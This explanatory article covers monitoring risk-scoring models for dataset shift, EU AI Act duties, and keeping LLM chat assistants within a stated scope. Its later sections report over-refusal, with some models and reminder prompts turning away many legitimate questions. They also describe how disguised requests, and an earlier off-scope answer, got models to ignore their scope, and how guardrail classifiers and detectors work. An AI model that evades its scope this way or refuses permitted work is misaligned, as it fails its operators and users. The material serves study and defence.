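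The overestimate itself is too large and consistent to be an accident of this kind. Arrests for most major types of crime in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s onwards. An earlier analysis of the same participants found that changes in behaviour and in policing contributed about equally to the difference between cohorts. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police priorities, gave nearly identical results. Either change makes a model's predictions of arrests wrong, but a judge who cares about crime would want to know whether behaviour or policing had changed, and arrest records can't be used to tell.

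The study shows that ten years can be enough to make a well-calibrated model badly wrong. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021), which shares three authors with the study, had raised this possibility two years earlier. The participants were a cross-section of the city, not defendants, so the study doesn't show that the PSA or any other court tool has errors of this size. Court tools also rely more on criminal records and usually predict over shorter periods.

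Montana and colleagues recommend updating tools often, giving more weight to recent data and looking for inputs that capture changes in society. New York City used a pretrial tool from 2003 until 2020 without updating it. In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026), a Vital City magazine article, Robert Sampson, one of the study's authors, argues that updates are necessary but not enough, because the links between risk factors and behaviour keep changing. Developers also cannot subtract a fixed amount from every estimate, because many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, and a correction made for falling crime would then make the estimates too low.

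Long follow-up limits how recent the data behind an updated model can be. If a model predicts outcomes from ages 17 to 24, complete outcomes are available only for people who are now at least 25, so even a new model would be based on data from people who turned 17 at least eight years ago. A tool that predicts outcomes over six months can use much more recent cases.

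## Choosing among the checks and acting on an alarm

Few public bodies can run every check, and some failures show up in only a few of them. The table below lists seven failures, most from real risk scores, and marks which checks would reveal each. It assumes staff carry out every check properly. Single-case flags and stream tests compare only inputs, using the developers' data as the reference. Outcome tracking covers a random sample and reports each group separately. "Change of policy" means one that alters outcomes but not inputs, such as the new benefit rules for salaried and self-employed applicants.

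| Failure | Documentation | Local validation | Single-case flags | Stream tests | Outcome tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign population | catches | catches | may catch | may catch | catches |
| Changed input definitions | catches | may catch | may catch | may catch | may catch |
| Variable fixed at one value | catches | may catch | cannot catch | catches | may catch |
| Swapped formulas | cannot catch | may catch | cannot catch | cannot catch | catches |
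| Wrong base rate | may catch | may catch | cannot catch | may catch | catches |
| Change of policy | may catch | cannot catch | cannot catch | cannot catch | catches |
| Change of purpose | may catch | cannot catch | cannot catch | cannot catch | cannot catch |

Swapped formulas are hard to catch because the mistake happens after the inputs arrive. When OxRec's software used the wrong formula for prisoners, the error didn't change their answers, so no test on those answers could have detected it. Reading the documentation would not have revealed it either, because the documentation described the correct formula. Local validation helps only if the analyst runs past cases through the installed software. A stream test on the risk estimates might have worked, but only if it tracked prisoners separately from everyone else. Checking the software's results for a few invented cases by hand takes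 less work than any of these.

A variable fixed at one value is easier to detect across many cases than in any single case. A record showing no severe mental illness looks normal, because most people don't have one. But if 3 percent of people do, the chance of finding none among 100 cases is just under 5 percent, and among 1,000 it is practically zero. The test has to cover every input to the formula, including those that staff never fill in.

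Local validation can miss a wrong base rate if the test cases come from the same selected set as the training data. For example, testing Smart Check on more of Amsterdam's past investigations would have made its base rate look right. Outcome tracking reveals the error quickly, because most of the flags turn out to be wrong.

None of the seven failures in the table is certain to trigger a single-case flag, because they mostly affect people whose answers look ordinary, and the flags are meant for unusual cases like the ship's cook. The flags would look more useful if the table included more data-entry mistakes and one-off oddities. Still, an agency that bought an out-of-distribution detector first would have little protection against the failures that have caused trouble so far.

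### What a small agency can afford

| Check | Main cost | Delay | Data needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | a few days of staff time, then regular reviews | none | the developers' records | knowledge of the form, the rules and the decision |
| Local validation | several weeks of analysis | weeks if outcomes are on file, otherwise the whole follow-up period | at least several hundred past cases with outcomes | a statistician, possibly from outside |
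| Single-case flags | time spent on false alarms | none | reference data | a programmer for rules, a data scientist for scores |
| Stream tests | little after the set-up | days to a month | hundreds or thousands of recent inputs | an analyst who can interpret an alarm |
| Outcome tracking | full checks every month | a month to several years | outcomes for a random sample | experienced caseworkers and an analyst |

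Outcome tracking is the most burdensome check for a small agency because it needs the same number of outcomes however few cases the agency handles. The benefits office fully checks 100 of its 10,000 monthly applications, or 1 percent. A town with 500 applications would also have to check 100, a fifth of them, to learn as much. If a full check takes two hours, that is 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job. The town could check 20 a month and wait five months for the same evidence. It could also pool its results with other towns that use the same model, although a pooled average can hide the model's failure in one town.

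Stream tests are less affected. Among 500 applications, the self-employed share typically varies by about two percentage points by chance, so the town would still usually notice a rise from 33 to 40 percent within a month or two.

Finding people with the right skills may be harder than finding the money. Rotalinti and colleagues expect that diagnosing a shift will require domain experts, data scientists and regulatory specialists to work together. They also note that new guidance on medical devices makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring. A town that buys a model could put a similar duty in the contract and have the supplier run the stream tests. The town's own caseworkers should do the full checks, because the supplier has an interest in good results.

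With a very small budget, a sensible order is to write down the intended context, recalculate some invented cases, and then fully check a small random sample every month. Stream tests can come next. Simple rules for single fields cost so little that they belong in the software from the start, but a score for whole cases can be added later.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm rarely reveals what has changed. Staff can look for the cause in this order:

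1. a fault in the data
2. a change in the population
3. a change in the relation between inputs and outcome
4. a change in how people use the score.

Data faults come first because they are quick to check and would distort every later step. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. Its performance suddenly dropped because new data management software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers changed how they prepared the inputs, and the model then worked with both the old and new software.

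The date of a change is often the best clue to its cause. The supplement also cites a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the switch to a new set of diagnosis codes. The frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20 percent. People's health doesn't change that fast, so an analyst who sees such a jump should compare its date with the log of software updates, new forms and new rules. As a guide, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that an abrupt shift takes days or weeks, while a gradual one, such as an ageing population, takes five to ten years.

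If the data are sound, the analyst checks which inputs have changed and asks staff why. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the benefits office may need more people to make phone calls, not a new model.

To find out whether the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed, caseworkers fully check a fresh random sample and the analyst compares estimates with results in each group. They also need to confirm that the outcome still means the same thing. In another study from the supplement, recorded cases of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after the US government introduced new billing codes. The recorded death rate among these patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had started labeling milder cases as sepsis. Recalibrating a model to the new numbers would have made it better at predicting billing codes rather than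 the illness itself.

A change in use comes last because it rarely sets off an alarm. To find one, someone has to read the access log, ask caseworkers what they do with the scores and look at a few files. They should do this on fixed dates as well as after an alarm.

Rotalinti and colleagues propose a different order, first checking whether performance has deteriorated, then examining the population and the measurements, and finally the labels. That works well when outcomes arrive within days, as they often do in hospitals. But a probation service that waited two years to learn whether performance had dropped would keep using a broken form all that time.

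If a sudden, large change affects decisions that could seriously harm people, the organisation should stop using the score before looking for the cause. For small, gradual changes, Rotalinti and colleagues recommend closer monitoring and recalibration during routine maintenance. They also recommend setting the thresholds for a warning and for action in advance. The number of people who would be treated differently is a useful measure because managers can understand it without knowing what an AUC is.

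### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the organisation would do without the model. Suppose the benefits office could phone applicants at random instead. The table is based on the earlier example, with employment type as the only input, and on the assumption that a call uncovers any error in the application.

| | Errors found per 100 calls, chosen by the model | Errors found per 100 calls, chosen at random | Response |
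|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 20 | 10 | keep the model |
| Covariate shift | 20 | 12.5 | keep the model and plan for more calls |
| Base-rate shift | 36 | 20 | recalibrate |
| Concept shift | 5 | 10 | suspend, then retrain |

After the concept shift, random calls would find twice as many errors as the model's choices. After the base-rate shift, the estimates are badly wrong, but the model still chooses much better than chance, so suspending it would mean finding fewer errors with the same number of calls.

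Affected cases should go to a person when they are few and a rule can identify them, as with the applications that shelter staff fill in. The person must have time for the case and should have knowledge that the model lacks. If a third of all cases need to go to a person, the organisation has in effect suspended the model.

Recalibration is the right fix when the model still ranks cases well but its estimates are too high or too low by a similar factor across all cases. A few hundred recent outcomes may be enough.

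Retraining is right when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed in different ways for different people, or when the meaning of an input has changed and nobody can convert the new values into the old ones. But it requires many outcomes from after the change, and none are available right after a sudden change. The benefits office's 100 monthly full checks would find about 10 errors a month, which is far too few to fit a model with dozens of inputs. If the office suspends the model and makes 3,333 random calls a month instead, it finds about 333 errors a month from all kinds of applicants, and it can train the new model on the results of those calls.

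Suspension is right when the model does worse than the alternative, when the possible harm is serious and nobody yet knows the cause, or when people use the score for an untested purpose. In the last case, blocking the new use may be enough, but recalibration and retraining would not help.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give hospitals similar advice in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They suggest recalibrating the model when a disease becomes more or less common, retraining it when a new treatment changes patients' risks, and considering temporarily deactivating it after an unexpected event such as an epidemic.

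### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The letter's main example is a widely sold model from Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, that the University of Michigan's hospital used to warn staff about possible sepsis. The hospital switched it off in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, because it was producing so many spurious alerts. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, made the decision, so this is partly an account by the people responsible.

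Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, add that nurses had reported too many alerts and that the pause came three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient. They also counted the alerts that the model generated at Michigan and in three other health systems:

| Weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
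|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

After one week, a count of alerts alone would have shown nothing unusual, because the number of patients was falling. The share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise, but that share is harder to interpret because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients. Even if the cancellations had removed only patients who would not have had an alert, the share would have risen only to about 14 percent, so cancellations alone can't explain the observed 21 percent.

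Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were in danger and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. The published evidence shows that the hospital noticed a problem and acted within weeks, but not whether patients did better as a result. It is also unclear how long the suspension was meant to last, because the letter describes the model as decommissioned, while Wong and colleagues describe the alerts as paused.

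The hospital had two advantages over the Dutch probation service. Nurses saw the alerts on every shift and could notice when the alerts no longer matched the patients, while probation workers often never learn whether someone reoffends. The hospital also had a committee with the authority to stop the model. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that no single person or body at the probation service was responsible for the risk tools, and that knowledge about them was spread across its three organisations. The Inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service could not fix the tool's faults quickly, but it had not studied the consequences of doing so, and the service warned of severe disruption.

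Stopping was also easier in Michigan because staff could treat sepsis as they had before the alerts. Wong and colleagues note that no sepsis warning system had been shown to reliably improve patients' outcomes, so the hospital probably lost little by switching its own off.

### When a person takes over

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person judges it well and independently. The probation service justified OxRec by arguing that professional judgement is better when combined with an algorithm than when used alone. If that is true, judgement without any tool could be worse than a tool with moderate faults. Nobody has published a comparison for the Dutch service. Its workers also have little chance to improve through experience, since they rarely find out how their cases end.

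In Amsterdam's pilot, neither staff nor Smart Check was clearly better at choosing which applications to investigate.

People may also copy the score they are supposed to check. Probation workers' final judgement matched OxRec in 78 percent of cases and the tools for sexual offences in 82 percent. If workers and OxRec each picked at random among three equally likely categories, they would agree only a third of the time. But high agreement doesn't prove copying, because both use much of the same information, such as earlier convictions.

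Other evidence makes some copying likely. The Inspectorate interviewed five probation workers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it meant they had to think and explain less, and that it could be decisive when they were in doubt. Others said they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could depart from the score. The Inspectorate also cites a statistical analysis by VU Amsterdam, which found that OxRec and criminal history most influenced workers' overall judgement of risk. For violent reoffending, OxRec had the most influence, although the university did not consider it decisive for the overall judgement.

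Experts in other fields have the same difficulty. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested that it helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they performed worse with it.

The probation service could measure copying directly. In a random sample of cases, workers would assign a risk category before seeing the OxRec score and a final one afterwards. If 65 percent of the first judgements matched OxRec and 78 percent of the final ones did, seeing the score would have raised agreement by 13 percentage points. Comparing both sets of judgements with later reoffending would show whether the changes made them more accurate.

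During a suspension, the organisation also has to remove the model's old scores from case files, because a worker who reads last year's "high" there is still using the suspended model's output.

### Legal duties to monitor and to stop

The EU AI Act will require organisations to do much of this for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and, if it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If the organisation has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

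In December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include certain risk assessments in criminal justice and decisions about public benefits |
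| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

Providers have a separate duty to monitor high-risk systems after launch. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated text of the Act's starting dates, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and lists no exception for this duty. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until the end of 2027, so the duty has little practical effect before then.

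The benefits office plans to launch its model in January 2027. If the model counts as high-risk, the office will have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the model's design after 2 December 2027. Whether retraining would count as such a change is debatable, and an office worried that it would count might recalibrate a model that needed retraining.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. As issued, it required these agencies to test such systems before use and keep monitoring them for problems, including those caused by changes in the data or context. Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place and had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless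 the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum does not bind state or local bodies, such as county bail courts or a city's benefits office.

Neither the Act nor the memorandum specifies how inaccurate a model must become before an agency has to stop using it. Each agency has to set that limit itself, and it can do so more honestly before launch than after an alarm.

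## Giving a general-purpose model a stated scope

Suppose the benefits office adds a chat assistant to its website so that applicants can ask about housing support at any hour. It rents a large language model from a technology company. The same model can write poems, repair software and explain tax law, because the company released it for many tasks and did not state one intended use. The six parts of an intended context stay almost empty until the office fills them in:

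| Part | The model as released | The office's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People | anyone | people who apply for housing support, or may do so |
| Place | anywhere | this city |
| Period | up to the end of the training data | version 12 of the benefit rules |
| Meaning of inputs | any text | questions typed into the chat window |
| Outcome | text that people rate as helpful | an answer that a caseworker would call correct |
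| Decision | none | the applicant fills in the form |

Without the right-hand column, the earlier checks have nothing to compare live cases with. The model's training data can't serve as reference data, because they cover a large part of the public web and companies rarely disclose them in detail. Even a complete copy would not help much. The ship's cook with wages in three currencies stands out among the office's old applications, but the web has plenty of text about ships, cooks and currencies. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, note that training on such broad data has blurred the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A familiar input may also still be out of scope, since much of the training text about housing support will concern other cities or old rules.

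The office can supply the missing context by stating a scope, meaning the set of requests its assistant should handle. It might write: "The assistant explains how to apply for housing support in this city. It does not say whether someone qualifies, and it does not give tax, legal or medical advice." Any other request is off-scope, even if the model could answer it perfectly. The office can then collect typical questions, have caseworkers write the correct answers, and count how many messages are off-scope. The company behind the model serves too many kinds of customers to do the same, so it must monitor usage in other ways.

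### A changed purpose under the EU AI Act

The wording of the scope can also determine who has which legal duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, an organisation counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The rule explicitly covers general-purpose systems. An assistant that only explains a form probably isn't high-risk. If the office let it assess who qualifies for support, the office would probably take on a provider's duties. An office that builds its own system for that purpose on a rented model would be the provider from the start.

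The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by handing over enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. None of this applies if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The European Commission's draft guidelines give companies another reason to include such a sentence. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a general-purpose system may cause difficulty if its provider has not clearly excluded high-risk uses. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission treats the system's purpose as high-risk if the provider does not exclude those uses consistently.

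A company that consistently rules out high-risk uses can therefore avoid the high-risk rules and owes no help under this provision to a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer would take on a provider's duties while knowing little about how the model fails. Another paragraph of the article may soften this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on information and technical access. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

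A separate rule covers changes to the model itself. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reports that an organisation becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training a rented model further on a few thousand of the office's letters would probably not have that effect, and writing instructions for it would not change the model. The finished assistant could still be high-risk because of its purpose.

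In practice the purpose may be hard to determine. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that this is a particular problem with general-purpose systems and with agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. If the assistant explains the income limit and an applicant replies with their income, the next answer could easily amount to assessing whether they qualify. The office therefore has both legal and practical reasons to check whether conversations stay within the scope.

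The high-risk rules for public benefits take effect in a year, but there is little official guidance on how to comply with them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

### Relying on instructions

The easiest way to enforce a scope is to write it into the system prompt, the instructions an application gives the model before the user's first message. The model must then detect and refuse off-scope requests by itself.

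Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, including one for bank customers and one for medical appointments. Each prompt described the assistant's role, the requests it should accept or refuse, a standard reply for off-scope requests, and a few examples. In each language, every assistant then received:

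- 50 in-scope questions, which ChatGPT wrote and three people checked
- 3,351 plain off-scope questions, taken from a large collection of factual multiple-choice exam questions
- the same 3,351 questions, disguised to look as if they were in scope.

If A is the share of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-scope questions, then

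score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of A, the percentage of in-scope questions the assistant accepts, and R, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-scope questions. An assistant that refuses everything or accepts everything scores 0. Qwen-3, for example, accepted 99.05 percent of in-scope questions, and it refused 99.32 percent of plain off-scope questions and 28.70 percent of disguised ones. Its R is therefore 64.01 and its score is 77.8.

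The table shows results in English as percentages. The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-scope refused | Disguised off-scope refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Mistral (24) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
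| Gemma-3 (27) | 74 | 94 | 18 | 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |

Lei and colleagues report averages for three of the open models, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.3. These models missed 12 percent of plain off-scope questions and about 83 percent of disguised ones. The paper gives the second figure as 71 percent, but its detailed results show that 71 is the drop in the refusal rate, in percentage points.

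The score can be a poor guide for an office whose users mostly ask in-scope questions. Suppose 950 of 1,000 messages are in scope and 50 are plainly off-scope. At the rates in the table, Mistral would refuse about 255 legitimate questions and Qwen-3 about 9, yet Mistral has the higher score. The exam questions are also easy to recognise as off-scope. An applicant is much more likely to ask the assistant about child benefit than about physics, and the test gives little evidence of how models handle such near misses.

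One off-scope answer can make others more likely. Lei and colleagues tested an assistant for staff questions by letting the model answer one disguised off-scope request and then continuing the conversation. Llama-3.3 had initially refused nearly all plain off-scope questions, but afterward it refused only 53 percent. Mistral still refused 99 percent of the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93 to 29 percent. When the office discovers an off-scope answer, it should start a new conversation before the applicant asks anything else.

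### Restating the scope

A long or confusing message can distract the model from instructions that came before it. Lei and colleagues therefore tried adding a short reminder after each user message, telling the model to focus on the system prompt again before it answers. The results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Score before | Score after | In-scope accepted before | In-scope accepted after |
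|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 54 | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen-3 (30) | 65 | 92 | 85 | 86 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 92 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 71 | 97 | 57 |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 64 | 51 | 74 | 37 |

The reminder raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent while barely reducing its acceptance of legitimate ones, but it made Gemma-3 refuse nearly two-thirds of legitimate questions. Mistral did better with the reminder in English, but in Hindi the reminder cut its acceptance of in-scope questions from 67 to 19 percent.

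They also asked the models to restate each request in its simplest form before responding, which raised Llama-3.3's score by 23 points and GPT-5's by 3, but lowered Gemma-3's by 6. An office can add either instruction in a minute, but it has to test the result on its own questions, in every language its applicants use.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already refused at least 95 percent of both kinds of off-scope questions, so current models may have little room to improve on this test. But a high score doesn't rule out failures under greater pressure. Lei and colleagues got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer an out-of-scope programming question by adding a further disguise.

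### Singapore's off-topic classifier

An organisation can also put a separate, smaller model in front of the assistant to check each message. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, known as GovTech, has used such a classifier internally since September 2024. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, explain how they built it without any messages from real users, which an organisation doesn't have before launch:

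1. Define an off-topic message as one that is irrelevant to the scope in the system prompt, and list difficult cases, such as very short messages.
2. Have a language model invent many system prompts, each with on-topic and off-topic messages.
3. Train a small classifier on these pairs, so that it returns a probability that a message is off-topic for a given system prompt.

The classifier takes the scope as an input, so the same classifier can serve a health assistant and a legal assistant. Commercial topic filters usually work differently. GovTech notes that two large cloud companies' products require customers to define categories of off-topic requests or supply examples. The benefits office could name some off-topic categories, such as tax and medicine, but it could hardly list every subject outside housing support.

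GPT-4o generated more than two million pairs, half of them off-topic, and Chua and colleagues used about 17,000 for most of their experiments. They trained two versions. One turns the scope and the message into separate lists of numbers and then compares them, while the other reads both as one text. On 17,201 new pairs, they compared these with other methods:

| Method | Flags that were right | Off-topic messages caught |
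|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads both texts together | 99% | 99% |
| Classifier that reads them separately | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini asked to label each message | 95% | 99% |
| Similarity between scope and message, no training | 97% | 42% |

The seemingly small advantage over instructions matters when most messages are on-topic. Assuming half the test pairs were off-topic, as in the full dataset, GPT-4o wrongly refused about 6 percent of on-topic messages and the better classifier about 1 percent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages to the benefits office are off-topic. GPT-4o would refuse about 49 of them along with 59 legitimate messages, so 45 percent of its refusals would be correct. The classifier would refuse about 50 along with 10 legitimate messages, so 84 percent of its refusals would be correct.

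These figures come from messages written by a language model, and people write differently. When a different model, Llama 3.1, wrote the test pairs, the better classifier caught 94 percent of the off-topic messages instead of 99. Chua and colleagues also tested both classifiers on other researchers' collections of harmful requests, which should nearly always be off-topic for an assistant with a narrow job. The ranking reversed on these collections. The version that reads the texts separately caught 99 percent of the requests in HarmBench, and the other caught 83 percent. On harmful requests specific to Singapore, they caught 86 and 74 percent. One test set is therefore a weak basis for choosing between them.

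The classifier takes about 0.03 seconds per message on an older graphics card. In GovTech's internal studies, the people who run each application typically set the threshold at a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of real messages after launch and retraining the classifier on them, which would also show how well it works in practice. They have not published results for real users.

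They tested mainly single messages in English. A follow-up such as "And for my brother?" may look off-topic without the rest of the conversation, so the office would need to give the classifier some earlier messages and test it that way. Their method also needs a reasonably narrow scope, because no message can be off-topic if the system prompt invites people to chat about anything.

### Detectors on internal activations

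A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. These numbers contain information about the topic, so a detector can use them to decide whether a request is in scope before the model writes an answer. Three methods from 2026 do this.

The usual approach averages a text's token activations and calculates the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the averages of ordinary texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide the difference between ordinary and foreign texts. Suppose each text has two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Ordinary texts have tokens at about (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and foreign ones have tokens at about (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

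AP-OOD instead learns a set of directions, and for each direction it gives more weight to the tokens that point that way:

d² = Σ_j (w_j · z_j − w_j · μ_j)²

Here w_j is a direction, z_j is the weighted average of the tokens in the new text, and μ_j is the weighted average of the tokens in ordinary texts. In the example, let w be (1, 1) and let nearly all the weight go to the token that points most in that direction. For an ordinary text, that token is (1, 1), which gives w · z = 2. For a foreign text, both tokens give 0. The squared difference is 4, so the detector can now separate the two kinds of text.

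Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model that summarizes BBC news articles, using other news, online discussions and chat conversations as foreign texts. With thresholds that accept 95 percent of ordinary articles, AP-OOD missed 4.7 percent of foreign texts on average, while the best earlier method missed 27.8 percent. On a translation model, AP-OOD still missed 70 percent, compared with 77 percent for the best earlier method. Each of these models had one task and known training data. To use the method on a general-purpose model, the benefits office would have to replace the training data with a collection of in-scope questions, and these experiments don't show how well that would work.

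*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for services built on language models. The detector first finds the layer in which a simple linear classifier best separates in-scope requests from some off-scope examples. It then uses only in-scope requests to set a conformal threshold that limits how many of them it rejects. Finally, it bets on the stream of rejections, as the benefits office could bet on the share of self-employed applicants. Suppose the detector rejects at most 5 percent of in-scope requests, but students start using the assistant for homework and the overall rejection rate rises to 20 percent. If the detector has bet on a 20 percent rate, its money typically grows a hundredfold within 30 to 40 requests.

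Li, Wang and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with other scores, including Mahalanobis distance. The table shows how often two of these detectors rejected each group of texts:

| In scope | Texts tested | Reject? | Linear classifier | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | texts from a translation test | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | sentence pairs from a reasoning test | yes | 40% | 0% |
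| Travel requests | banking requests | yes | 94% | 92% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | yes | 4% | 18% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | the same kinds in different words | no | 13% | 100% |
| Film reviews | new film reviews | no | 6% | 5% |

Both detectors easily separated travel requests from banking requests, but neither could separate two sets of banking requests. On the second task, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, although it reached 0.96 on banking requests in another experiment. The difference probably depends on how closely the off-scope examples used to fit the classifier resembled those in the test. For the benefits office, questions about housing support and child benefit may be about as hard to separate as the two sets of banking requests.

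The rewording test is even more worrying, because the Mahalanobis detector rejected every legitimate banking request that a language model had reworded without changing its meaning. The detector correctly flagged the wording as unusual, but the scope depends only on what people ask. An applicant who uses a chatbot to polish a question could be turned away for the same reason.

Shaheen and Mendelson use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a layer's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "business acquisitions". Their detector keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, after removing very common ones, and learns from in-scope texts which features tend to follow each other from layer to layer. It estimates the probability that feature i leads to feature j in the next layer as

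p(j | i) = (C_ij + α) / (N_i + αD)

C_ij is how often feature j followed feature i in the in-scope texts, N_i is the total for all features that followed i, and D is the number of features. The small constant α keeps unseen transitions from getting a probability of zero. A request with many improbable transitions gets a high score.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared the feature detector with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text is under a model further trained on in-scope texts than under the original model. When newsgroup posts were in scope and film reviews or other texts were out of scope, the feature detector had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99, while the likelihood ratio scored over 0.99. The feature detector did better when only one of four news topics was in scope, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.98 on the smaller of two models, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the likelihood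 ratio. On a collection with 150 narrow kinds of in-scope request, the feature detector's AUC fell to 0.74 on the smaller model and 0.84 on the larger one. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the features are too coarse to tell so many kinds apart.

The readable features make some errors easier to understand. When business news was in scope, the detector accepted a technology article about Intel's profits because its features concerned revenue and financial performance. A caseworker who saw this might conclude that the article belonged in scope and was mislabeled.

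All three methods need access to the model's activations. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers has that access, but a customer who uses a company's model over the internet usually doesn't. The benefits office would therefore have to rely on instructions and a separate classifier, or run the detector on a second, open model.

### A guarantee for single texts

Tests like these can't show that a model will refuse every off-scope request, because somebody may think of a wording that nobody tested. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a method called VALID that gives a mathematical guarantee for any request. It checks the answer instead of the request, and it uses two models. L is the general-purpose model, and G is a small guide model trained only on in-scope text. For a request x, VALID works as follows:

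1. L writes an answer y that is N tokens long.
2. Calculate L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to the request, and G(y), the probability of the same text under the guide model.
3. Return the answer if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] is at most kN, where k is a limit that the organisation chooses.
4. Otherwise try again, up to T times in total, and then refuse.

An in-scope answer should be fairly probable under both models, so it passes. A clever request to a health assistant may make instructions for tax fraud probable under L, but they remain very improbable under a guide that has processed only health texts.

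The guarantee follows in two steps. VALID returns y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance of writing and returning y in any one attempt can't be higher than that. With T attempts, the chance is at most T times as high:

P(VALID returns y) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The request x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The guide never receives it, so no wording can raise the limit.

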